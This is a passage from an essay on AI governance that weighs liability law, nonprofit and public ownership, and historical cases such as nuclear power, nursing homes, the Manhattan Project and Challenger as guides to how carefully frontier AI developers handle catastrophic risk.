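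In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability should be the centre of AI policy, disagreeing with three other writers who want it mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. But he accepts that if warning shots turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems in advance, as they do medicines. This is a large concession for catastrophic risk, because nobody knows how many warnings there will be.

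### The Price-Anderson Act

Lawmakers may limit how much an industry has to pay for its worst risks, as Congress did with American nuclear power. In the 1950s Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, and the prevailing view was that they would not if they faced unlimited claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore capped their liability.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how US law limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the cost, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and these payments come to roughly $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would then decide whether to provide more. In return for the limit, operators must give up most of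 their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims should be paid faster than through ordinary lawsuits.

No American accident has come close to the cap. The largest payout followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, about half that amount.

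The cap is a subsidy, as critics say, because operators don't pay to insure against the worst accidents. A site with a single reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, but this buys only the first $500 million of cover. The industry says it could not build new reactors without the cap, and in 2024 Congress extended the system to 2065.

It is harder to say whether the cap was a mistake. Weil notes that nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas, so a law requiring operators to insure against every imaginable accident might have kept a good technology off the market. Congress also combined the cap with strict safety rules, which probably did more than the threat of damages to keep reactors safe. Weil thinks this approach suits nuclear power better than AI, because engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful AI system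 safe.

Price-Anderson therefore counts against the idea that the law will make firms pay for the catastrophes they cause. Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability because full liability threatened an industry it wanted. An AI industry that governments regard as vital to national security could expect similar help. Giving the work to nonprofits would not restore the threat of damages either. The same law lets the Department of Energy cover all the damages owed by contractors that run its nuclear facilities, and nonprofit contractors can be fined for breaking safety rules only up to the fees they earn.

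### Harm that nobody can undo

The idea that firms should make money while others deal with the side effects has another weakness. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree with Friedman that companies can leave charity to shareholders, who can donate the profits paid out to them just as effectively. But they argue that this reasoning fails when a company does damage that shareholders cannot reverse. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. A shareholder could donate her dividends to gun control, but Walmart might well do more good by not selling the magazines in the first place.

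A civilisation-scale catastrophe is the extreme case of harm that shareholders cannot undo with their dividends. Hart and Zingales conclude that managers should follow what shareholders want, which may include less harm to others, and that shareholders should vote on such choices. In their model, a shareholder gives damage done to other people some weight between zero and one. She votes for the cleaner option if the damage avoided, multiplied by that weight, exceeds the lost profit.

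In the launch example, she would vote to wait if she gave other people's losses only about 5% of the weight she gave the company's profit. Most people probably care at least that much about strangers, but their concern can affect the decision only if they get a vote. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in, and will otherwise pay full price for shares in a harmful company. If that is right, shareholders' concern for strangers won't lower the share price of a company that launches recklessly, even if most of them would have voted against the launch. Anthropic's new shareholders have almost no say in the company, so they could not stop such a launch.

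Friedman's followers would answer that limiting such risks is the government's job. Hart and Zingales have less faith in the political process, and add that some duties, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a regulation. Careful AI development may be one of these. A regulator can order a year of testing, but the company knows better which tests would find a real problem, and it loses money if it reveals them. Hart and Zingales admit, however, that managers given more freedom can serve their own interests while claiming to act ethically.

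### What the law requires of AI developers

By late 2026, the main laws on frontier AI require developers to study and report their models' risks, but do little to make them pay for those risks. The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it normally identifies by the computing power used to train them. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

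Several American states have written their own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act imposes similar duties, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 addresses the same subject.

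In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies also signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the California and New York laws make developers buy insurance against a catastrophe or get a licence before they train a model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 2026, lets people injured by defective software claim compensation without proving negligence, but a company still can't pay damages that exceed its assets.

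The fines are small compared with the gains from launching early. An early launch was worth an extra $4.4 billion to the firm in the example, and New York's maximum fine is less than a thousandth of that. A European fine could reach $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, which is too little to change the decision. The Commission's power to make a company withdraw a model from the European market is a more serious threat, because the company could lose the revenue it launched early to earn.

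## Would a mission-driven developer be more careful?

If the law will not make firms pay for the catastrophes they cause, society could give the work to people who are not allowed to keep the profit. Economists and legal scholars have worked out when this should make an organisation more careful, mostly by thinking about ordinary services such as nursing homes, schools and prisons. Their results apply only partly to dangerous technology, because a bad nursing home harms its own residents, whereas an AI accident could kill people with no connection to the developer.

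### Quality that buyers cannot check

Someone who pays for famine relief abroad can't see whether the food arrives, so a for-profit company could deliver half of it and keep the rest of the money. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, argued in 1980 that nonprofits exist largely because of this problem, which he called contract failure. A nonprofit's managers aren't allowed to keep the surplus, so they gain less by cheating, and donors have more reason to trust them. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives nursing care as another example, because the person paying can rarely watch it being done.

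An AI developer's customers have a similar problem. They can tell whether a model writes good code, but not how hard the developer looked for dangerous behaviour before releasing it. After OpenAI announced that it would move to a for-profit structure, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) revisited Hansmann's theory and discussed why companies choose the nonprofit form, given how inefficient they can become without shareholders in control.

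Hansmann himself thought contract failure was much weaker in the services that nonprofits typically sell than in those they fund with donations, and AI developers mostly sell services. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory*, a 2026 article in the American Business Law Journal, goes further, finding that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It argues that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating is a mistake, since a manager with little to gain may also have little to lose.

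A more basic problem with catastrophic risk is that, although the nonprofit form reassures the people who pay a developer, it gives them no reason to reward the developer for protecting outsiders.

### Giving up the profit

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned Hansmann's idea into a simple model. A founder sells a product and collects payment before deciding how good to make it, and no court can verify the quality. A for-profit founder keeps whatever is left over as cash, while a nonprofit founder can spend it only on perks such as better offices and longer holidays, which are worth less to him than cash. Either founder also suffers personally for shoddy work, through a damaged reputation or a bad conscience.

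Suppose skipping a test saves a dollar but bothers the founder as much as losing 70 cents would. If he owns a firm, he keeps the dollar, so he skips the test. If he heads a nonprofit, the saving would only get him perks worth perhaps 50 cents, so he runs the test.

Let q be quality, c(q) the cost of providing it, and c′(q) the cost of the last unit. Let b be the founder's personal loss, in dollars, from each unit of quality he leaves out, and d the value to him of a dollar's worth of perquisites, which is less than one. The founder of a for-profit firm raises quality until c′(q) = b. The founder of a nonprofit raises it until d × c′(q) = b, or c′(q) = b/d. If d is 0.5, the nonprofit founder will pay up to twice as much for the last unit of quality. Even an entirely selfish founder may prefer the nonprofit form, because customers who expect better quality will pay a higher price.

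If b is zero, meaning that the founder does not mind harming anyone and his reputation would not suffer, both founders choose the same low quality. Giving up profit can therefore only strengthen a concern that the founder already has. And if d is close to one, the rule makes little difference. This could easily happen in AI, where a scientist may want a huge computing cluster or the fame of being first almost as much as money, and a nonprofit can legally give him either.

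Glaeser and Shleifer add that the promise is worthless if the founder can later convert the nonprofit into a firm and keep the gains. They also expect very profitable organisations to avoid the nonprofit form, since their founders would be giving up too much. That suggests nonprofits are unlikely to build advanced AI, which investors expect to be extremely profitable. Nonprofits may be better suited to testing it. Glaeser and Shleifer observe that diamond dealers are ordinary businesses, but the institute that certifies diamonds is a nonprofit. This is presumably so that buyers don't have to worry that dealers have corrupted it.

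### Cost-cutting that the contract allows

A government that wants a dangerous technology developed can hire a firm or do the work itself. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, studied this choice, mainly with prisons in mind. They start from the premise that no contract can cover everything. For example, the contractor at one immigration detention centre in New Jersey found that it could, without breaking its contract, hire guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses.

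In their model, a manager can work on cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or on improving quality. A private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone, but to be paid for an improvement he must negotiate with the government, and he gets half the gain. A public employee needs the government's permission to do either. He gets at most half the gain, and less if the government could carry out his idea without him.

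Let S(e) be the money saved by effort e on cutting costs, and H(e) the harm this does to quality. The contractor continues until S′(e) = 1, where another dollar's worth of effort saves only a dollar. It would be better for society if he stopped earlier, when S′(e) − H′(e) = 1, but he ignores the harm because it falls on the government. The public employee cuts costs too little, and usually does less than the contractor to improve quality.

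Governments should therefore do the work themselves when the harm from cost-cutting is almost as large as the savings, provided that improvements are unimportant or public employees have nearly as much reason to make them as private contractors. Hart and his co-authors would have governments run prisons, the police and foreign policy. They would leave weapons production to private firms, because a government can specify what a missile must do and better designs matter a great deal.

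AI development has features of both. A government can specify how well a model must write code, but not how carefully the developer should look for signs that it might escape control. The potential harm from cost-cutting favours public development because it is much greater than Hart and colleagues allow for. They assume that it never exceeds the saving. In the earlier example of the firm that could launch now or test for a year, skipping the test earned an extra $5 billion if nothing went wrong and added $90 billion of expected harm.

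But the improvements that matter most in AI may be new safety methods, and a public employee has less reason to invent them. The basic model also assumes that officials want only what is good for society. When Hart and colleagues later drop this assumption, they find that corrupt officials privatise too much and that officials who want to reward political supporters with jobs privatise too little.

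Another argument for keeping nuclear weapons in public hands is that a government can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason. If a company owned the weapons, the government would have to wait until the company clearly broke its contract, which might be too late. The same argument applies to any developer whose system could threaten a state, however careful its staff are.

### Staff who believe in the work

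Many doctors, teachers and researchers care about their work for its own sake. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, asked what this does to pay and effort. In their model, a worker's effort is the probability that a project succeeds, and the employer can reward success but cannot observe effort. The worker chooses

effort = bonus + motivation,

where motivation is the value he privately places on success.

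Suppose a project's success is worth $600,000 to the employer, and reaching a success probability of e costs the worker e²/2 million dollars' worth of effort. If the worker cares only about money and has no better offer, the employer does best to promise a $300,000 bonus for success, and the project succeeds 30% of the time. If the worker also values success itself at $200,000, the best bonus falls to $200,000 and the project succeeds 40% of the time. The employer gets better work for a smaller bonus. Similarly, OpenAI could hire its first researchers for less than its rivals paid.

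However, this model does not include accidents. Staff who share a mission work harder at whatever their employer counts as success. They will put more effort into testing if they joined to prevent disasters, but if they joined to cure diseases with AI, they will build faster and may see a delay as a betrayal of the patients.

Besley and Ghatak also expect mission-driven organisations to resist change, because a new direction that pleases the leaders can demoralise the staff. This resistance could protect a safety policy from a board that wanted to weaken it, but it would make it harder to cancel a project that had become too dangerous. When private firms pay much more, mission-driven employers have to offer larger bonuses, so money regains some of its influence.

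### Counting everyone's losses and launching anyway

The firm in the earlier example skipped a year of testing that would have cut the chance of a $10,000 billion accident from 1% to 0.1%, because it could lose no more than its own assets. A developer that counted everyone's losses and saw no benefit to others in moving faster would spend the year testing.

But people usually join a mission because they expect the technology to do great good, so they will also count the year of benefits that the world would lose by waiting. If they think that year is worth more than about $86 billion, they will launch immediately too. At $200 billion, the launch looks to them like this, in billions of dollars:

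99% × (20 + 200) − 1% × 10,000 = 117.8

Testing is worth only 5.0. If their estimates are right, launching is also the right choice. But if the true chance of an accident is 5%, the launch is worth

95% × (20 + 200) − 5% × 10,000 = −291.

If a year of testing would still have cut the risk tenfold, waiting would have been about $256 billion better.

The table shows how much risk different developers would accept before they chose to wait, again assuming that testing cuts the risk tenfold.

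| Developer | Launches at once if it believes the risk is below |
| --- | --- |
| Firm that counts only what it can lose | 7.9% |
| Counts all harm, sees no benefit to others in speed | 0.06% |
| Counts all harm, values the extra year at $200 billion | 2.2% |
| Counts all harm, values the extra year at $1,000 billion | 10% |

A developer with high enough hopes for AI accepts more risk than the selfish firm, and those hopes don't have to be unrealistic. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If a developer expects AI to cure it a year sooner and values each life at only $100,000, that benefit alone is worth $1,000 billion to them.

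A mission thus corrects the neglect of other people's losses, but it doesn't reduce optimism and can increase it. People who think a technology will do little good, or is too dangerous to build, rarely apply to build it. Those who do apply have often given up money for the cause, which makes it harder for them to admit it was a mistake. They may also count their own good intentions as a safeguard. This argument is based on how such organisations recruit, not on measurements of their staff, and it might not apply to a laboratory that deliberately hired pessimists.

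### Five well-meaning developers

A group of developers may be unreliable even if each one is quite reliable. Suppose five developers can each build the same dangerous system. All of them want only what is best for humanity, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the launch to be safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them launches, which is enough to cause a catastrophe. With twenty developers, the chance of at least one launch is 88%.

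Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when several purely altruistic people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is good for the group. They call this the unilateralist's curse. The person who acts tends to be the one who has most underestimated the harm. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value.

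A 10% error rate would be much less worrying if the five developers decided together. If they launched only when a majority thought it was safe, at least three would have to make the same mistake, which has a chance of under 1%. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. The developers could follow it by deliberating first, holding a vote, or deferring to what the others believe.

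The calculation depends on the errors being independent. If all five developers relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be wrong together. The chance of at least one launch would then fall towards 10%, but a vote would also give much less protection.

Conformity has drawbacks too. If each of five developers had a veto and a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, the group would block a safe launch 41% of the time. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a good objection for most inventions, since a bad one usually fails and a good one can spread. It is weaker for a technology that could cause a catastrophe, because a group can reconsider a launch it wrongly blocked but may not survive a dangerous one.

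The curse also applies to profit-seeking firms, and their incentives are worse. But it is a reason to doubt that the world becomes safer whenever another well-meaning group starts a laboratory. Each new laboratory adds another chance of a mistaken launch, unless it persuades the others to wait.

### Moral licensing

In psychology, moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good then feel free to behave worse. For example, people at a laboratory that had published its safety research might feel entitled to take a risk with its next launch.

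The evidence for moral licensing is shaky. A 2015 meta-analysis, cited in Donnelly's *Moral Licensing* (2024), pooled earlier studies and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. A large replication project reproduced a well-known experiment, but with a weaker effect than the original. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* retested a 2009 study in which people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity. None of the three attempts, the largest with 940 participants, confirmed the result.

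Journals also publish positive findings more readily than negative ones, which inflates the average effect. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this in two ways. One correction left no effect and the other left an effect of 0.18. They thought the first estimate might be too low and the second too high.

*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) suggests one reason for the disagreement. Across 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, the effect size was 0.65 when someone was watching the participants and 0.13 when no one was. Correcting for publication bias reduced these figures to 0.51 and roughly zero. People may therefore be relying more on the credit they have earned with an audience than on a flattering view of themselves.

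AI developers announce their missions in public, so they have an audience. But volunteers in psychology experiments are a poor guide to how a board decides whether to release a model, so moral licensing deserves much less weight than optimism in judging mission-driven developers. If it matters at all, it may be because regulators and journalists ask fewer questions of a company known for its concern about safety.

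### Who can stop a failing project

A for-profit company's shareholders can sell their shares, lenders can refuse to lend to it, and a rival can buy it and replace its managers if it is badly run. Glaeser, in *The Governance of Not-for-Profit Firms*, finds no comparable outside pressure on nonprofits. Only the board checks the managers, and board members rarely answer to anyone outside the organisation. He expects many nonprofits to end up resembling workers' cooperatives, run largely for their staff. *Agents Without Principals* adds that, without shareholders demanding profits, a nonprofit can become wasteful or spend money on activities its patrons would refuse to fund if they knew about them.

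The staff of an AI laboratory may want to train larger models because the research is exciting. If a wealthy donor has already funded the laboratory, it could keep training them for years after outsiders had concluded that the project was a mistake. A firm in the same position would run out of customers or investors.

Customers and investors are good at stopping projects that lose money, but they have little reason to stop one that is profitable and dangerous, so lacking their discipline is less of a disadvantage for a nonprofit than it sounds. A nonprofit that sells its products also depends on customers, and Glaeser regards competition in outside markets as the main check on its staff. Such a nonprofit has some of the discipline of a firm, but also some of the pressure to launch early.

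### When a mission makes people careful

A mission can produce care only if the people in charge would mind harming outsiders (Glaeser and Shleifer's b is well above zero) and can't get the rewards of recklessness in some other way (their d is well below one). A founder who owns billions of dollars of shares is still tempted by money, whatever the charter says. A salaried scientist who wants to be first is similarly tempted, and a nonprofit would need to reward him for cancelling a dangerous project as well as for finishing a successful one.

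The mission also has to include avoiding harm. A mission like "Bring the benefits of AI to everyone" gives staff a reason to hurry. A developer could balance this by setting a limit on acceptable risk before it has a finished system to sell or be proud of.

Somebody who does not share the developer's hopes should then estimate the risk. Suppose independent testers told both the firm in the table and the developer that values the extra year at $200 billion that the chance of an accident was 5%. The firm would launch anyway, because 5% is below its limit of 7.9%. The mission-driven developer would wait, because its limit is 2.2%, so honest testing could prevent a disaster there. But the developer that values the extra year at $1,000 billion would also launch, unless someone with the power to forbid it did so.

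## What does the record of other industries and state programmes show?

In theory, nonprofits skimp less on quality than for-profit firms when buyers cannot check it. Health care is a good test because for-profit, nonprofit and public organisations have done the same work for decades, and researchers can compare deaths among their patients.

### Hospitals and dialysis clinics

In 2002 P. J. Devereaux and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 15 comparisons of deaths in private for-profit and nonprofit American hospitals, covering about 38 million patients between 1982 and 1995. They found that adults were 2% more likely to die in a for-profit hospital, with a margin of error from 0.3% to 3.8%, according to *Does Ownership Matter?* (Herrera, Rada and colleagues, 2014). If 100 of every 1,000 patients died at nonprofit hospitals, about 102 would die at for-profit ones. One study of maternity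 hospitals found a larger gap of 9.5% in deaths around birth.

Two of the studies suggest that staffing explains part of the gap. When researchers compared only hospitals with similar staffing, the gap shrank from 6% to 4% in one study and from 3% to 1% in the other. For-profit hospitals employed fewer highly skilled staff, and some patients probably died as a result.

None of the studies was a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed in unmeasured ways, which could matter when the gap is only 2%. Devereaux and colleagues thought that any remaining bias probably made the harm look smaller than it was, since nonprofits looked better once researchers adjusted for how ill their patients were. But the results also varied between studies more than chance would explain.

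The same team pooled eight studies of dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and found 9% more deaths at for-profit clinics. A later study, *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities*, followed patients from 1998 to 2003 and found similar death rates at both kinds of clinic. Patients at for-profit clinics had better results on a standard measure of how well dialysis cleans the blood, but fewer of them were on the waiting list for a transplant. One possible reason is that a clinic loses a customer when a patient gets a new kidney.

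More recent results for heart attacks are mixed too. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that 6.26% of patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals, compared with 6.53% at nonprofits. But patients from for-profit hospitals were more likely to need an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days.

Herrera and colleagues looked at 15 reviews of ownership in health care and discarded six as too flawed to rely on. They concluded from the other nine that for-profit providers had higher death rates and charged more than nonprofits, but found no clear difference between public providers and either kind of private provider. One of the nine, by Eggleston and colleagues, found that the ranking of hospitals varied with the region, period and data source. Health care therefore gives modest support to nonprofits, but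 almost none to the idea that a state will be more careful than a firm.

### Nursing homes

Nursing homes fit the theory better than hospitals, because many residents are too frail or confused to complain. In *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003. In 40 of them, every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofit homes, compared with only three in which every such difference favoured for-profit homes.

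*Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* pooled results for the four most common measures of quality. Nonprofit homes had 11% more or better-qualified staff than for-profit homes, and their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure ulcers, which are wounds from lying too long in one position. Nonprofits also tied residents down less often and broke fewer government rules, but those differences could have been due to chance. The paper estimated that American residents would have about 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran all the homes. That estimate assumes that ownership causes the gap, which the studies could not establish because they only observed existing homes. The nonprofit group also included publicly owned homes.

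How for-profit nursing homes compare with others varies between countries. A large Australian study, *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*, found that residents of for-profit homes had a 13% higher risk of death in big cities and a 17% higher risk in nearby regional areas, after adjusting for age, sex and other illnesses. They were no more likely to go to hospital in an emergency. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* found that for-profit homes had slightly lower quality in the cheaper price groups, but not in the most expensive. The Swedish study *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes. Public homes had more staff than private ones but were worse at carrying out the steps of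 good care.

A home's owners may also have chosen its location and residents, which makes all these comparisons hard to interpret. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) gives better evidence of cause and effect because it studies homes that changed hands. Private equity firms, which buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and usually try to resell them at a profit within a few years, bought 1,674 American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. The study compares these homes, before and after the sale, with other for-profit homes, using the records of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people.

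A simple before-and-after comparison showed 2% more deaths during the stay and the 90 days after it. But the new owners had also started to take healthier patients, which made their homes look safer than they were. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using the fact that people tend to choose a home close by. Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill a patient is, so choosing by distance assigns patients to owners almost at random. With this method, the increase in deaths was 11%.

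After a sale, the homes' interest payments more than tripled, and nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, spent 3% fewer hours with each patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, and quality seems to have held up for the sickest patients, so the extra deaths were mostly among lower-risk patients.

The main weakness is that the method can't fully rule out that private equity firms chose to buy homes with unusual prospects. The study also compares for-profit owners with each other, so it can't show what a nonprofit would have done. But it shows that a stronger and more urgent profit motive can kill people even in an industry already run for profit.

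### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Nuclear power seems to show the opposite. Until the late 1990s, state regulators set the price of power from American reactors to cover the electricity companies' costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that had to sell at the market price. Some people feared the new owners would neglect safety to make money quickly.

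Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved instead. She compared changes at the reactors that changed hands with changes at those that did not. The two groups had similar safety records beforehand, and the timing of the sales depended mainly on state electricity laws, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. An earlier version in Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, covers 103 reactors and gives these estimates:

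| Event | Change after the sale | Change for the same amount of electricity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −42% |

These events are rare, so the estimates in the middle column are imprecise and could be due to chance. The estimates in the last column are stronger because the reactors ran for more of the year after the sale, which gave more opportunities for something to go wrong.

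In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis for unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Competition probably did not make these plants noticeably more dangerous, and may have made them safer.

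Both groups of reactors belonged mostly to profit-seeking companies. Like the private equity evidence, Hausman's study examines what happens when owners have more to gain from profit. It doesn't test whether a nonprofit would run a reactor more safely than a profit-seeking company.

### Why care homes and reactors respond differently

A reactor earns money only while it runs. Hausman cites figures showing that a nuclear plant costs about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, compared with about 4.1 cents for a fossil-fuel plant. If a fossil-fuel plant sets the market price, a large reactor loses roughly $450,000 each day it is shut. Under the old rules, its owner could often charge customers for the replacement power, but after the sale the new owner had to bear the loss. One new owner flew a specialist and his equipment between plants by company jet to repair a generator.

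A nursing home with too few assistants loses much less. If a resident gets a pressure ulcer because nobody turned her over, the home usually still gets paid. The average American home gets three quarters of its income from the government, and families respond weakly, if at all, to published quality ratings. Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell mainly in homes that depended heavily on Medicare.

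Profit tends to improve safety when a failure that hurts people also stops the owner's income. Hausman (2014) warns that this depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe nuclear plant, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. She adds that competition could worsen dangers that don't interrupt the sale of electricity, such as careless storage of used fuel and poor security.

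Checking for a danger sometimes requires the owner to shut down and lose revenue. In 2001 the American nuclear regulator suspected cracks in the lids of several reactor vessels and wanted FirstEnergy, an Ohio company, to shut its Davis-Besse plant for an inspection by the end of the year. The company asked for more time, and the regulator let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's cooling water. The regulator's inspector general concluded that concern for the company's finances had influenced the decision to allow the delay.

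AI has both kinds of danger. A model that deletes customers' files costs its developer money, but a model that works well and could also help someone make a virus earns as much as a safe one.

### The Manhattan Project

Hospitals and power plants rarely endanger a whole society. Governments and publicly funded scientists have done most of the work that might do so, and they did not do it for profit.

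The United States started the Manhattan Project in 1942 largely because physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, an American intelligence team read papers that German physicists had left in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued at full speed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested its first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

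Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left the Manhattan Project in December 1944 when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. In a 1985 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he gave his view of why the others stayed. The most common reason, he thought, was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right before discussing how the bomb should be used. Some believed it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others feared for their careers, and most were content to let somebody else decide.

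The people in charge had further reasons to continue. Rotblat recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior official, warned President Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if $2 billion of secret spending produced nothing. Rivalry with Germany had started the project. Once Germany was out of the race, curiosity, the war in the Pacific, the money already spent and a new rival kept it going.

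The same scientists were careful about the worst danger they could think of. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air radiated it away, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found that Teller had made unrealistic assumptions. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later set out the full argument. Even using deliberately pessimistic figures for how readily nitrogen fuses, they found that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion supplied it.

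They were right, but their report, dated a year after the first test, ended by recommending further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. A mistake about nitrogen could have killed everyone, and in 1954 scientists from the same laboratory, Los Alamos, made a similar mistake about lithium. They tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll and expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. The fallout made people ill on nearby islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

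Because the project was secret, only a few people knew about this risk or could check the calculation. A company might have been tempted to skip the calculation, but it would have had no more reason than the project did to tell the public about the risk.

### Sverdlovsk and Challenger

Secrecy did more direct harm in the Soviet Union. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. In a 1994 article in Science, Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been on Monday 2 April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line.

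Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, gave a second-hand account of the cause in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*. A worker removed a clogged air filter and left a note, but nobody recorded the removal in the logbook, and the next shift started the machines without a filter. Any laboratory could make that mistake, but this one was close to a large city. It had no outside inspectors because the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons and could not admit to making them. The secrecy also made it harder for local doctors to work out what was killing their patients.

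The Soviet Union had created the programme because of its rivalry with the United States, and many of the programme's staff believed that the Americans secretly had one too. The anthrax accident stayed small partly because the disease hardly ever spreads from person to person. According to Alibek, the programme also worked with smallpox, which does spread between people.

NASA, the American space agency, worked in public, but its schedule pushed it towards a similar failure. It had promised Congress a space shuttle that would fly often and cheaply, and planned 24 flights a year by 1990, but flew only nine in 1985. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. The crew returned safely each time, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalisation of deviance.

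On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for freezing weather, and they feared the boosters' rubber seals would fail in the cold. NASA's managers objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

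Challenger was a public agency's launch, but the profit motive also played a part in the accident. NASA was in a hurry, and its contractor Thiokol wanted to keep NASA's business. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that Thiokol's managers had changed their advice "in order to accommodate a major customer".

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to fail. Engineers tended to put the chance at about 1 in 100 flights, and managers at about 1 in 100,000. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers showed the kind of optimism that worries critics of mission-driven developers. The engineers worked on the same mission and judged the risk much more accurately, but they lacked the authority to stop the launch.

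### Biologists who paused

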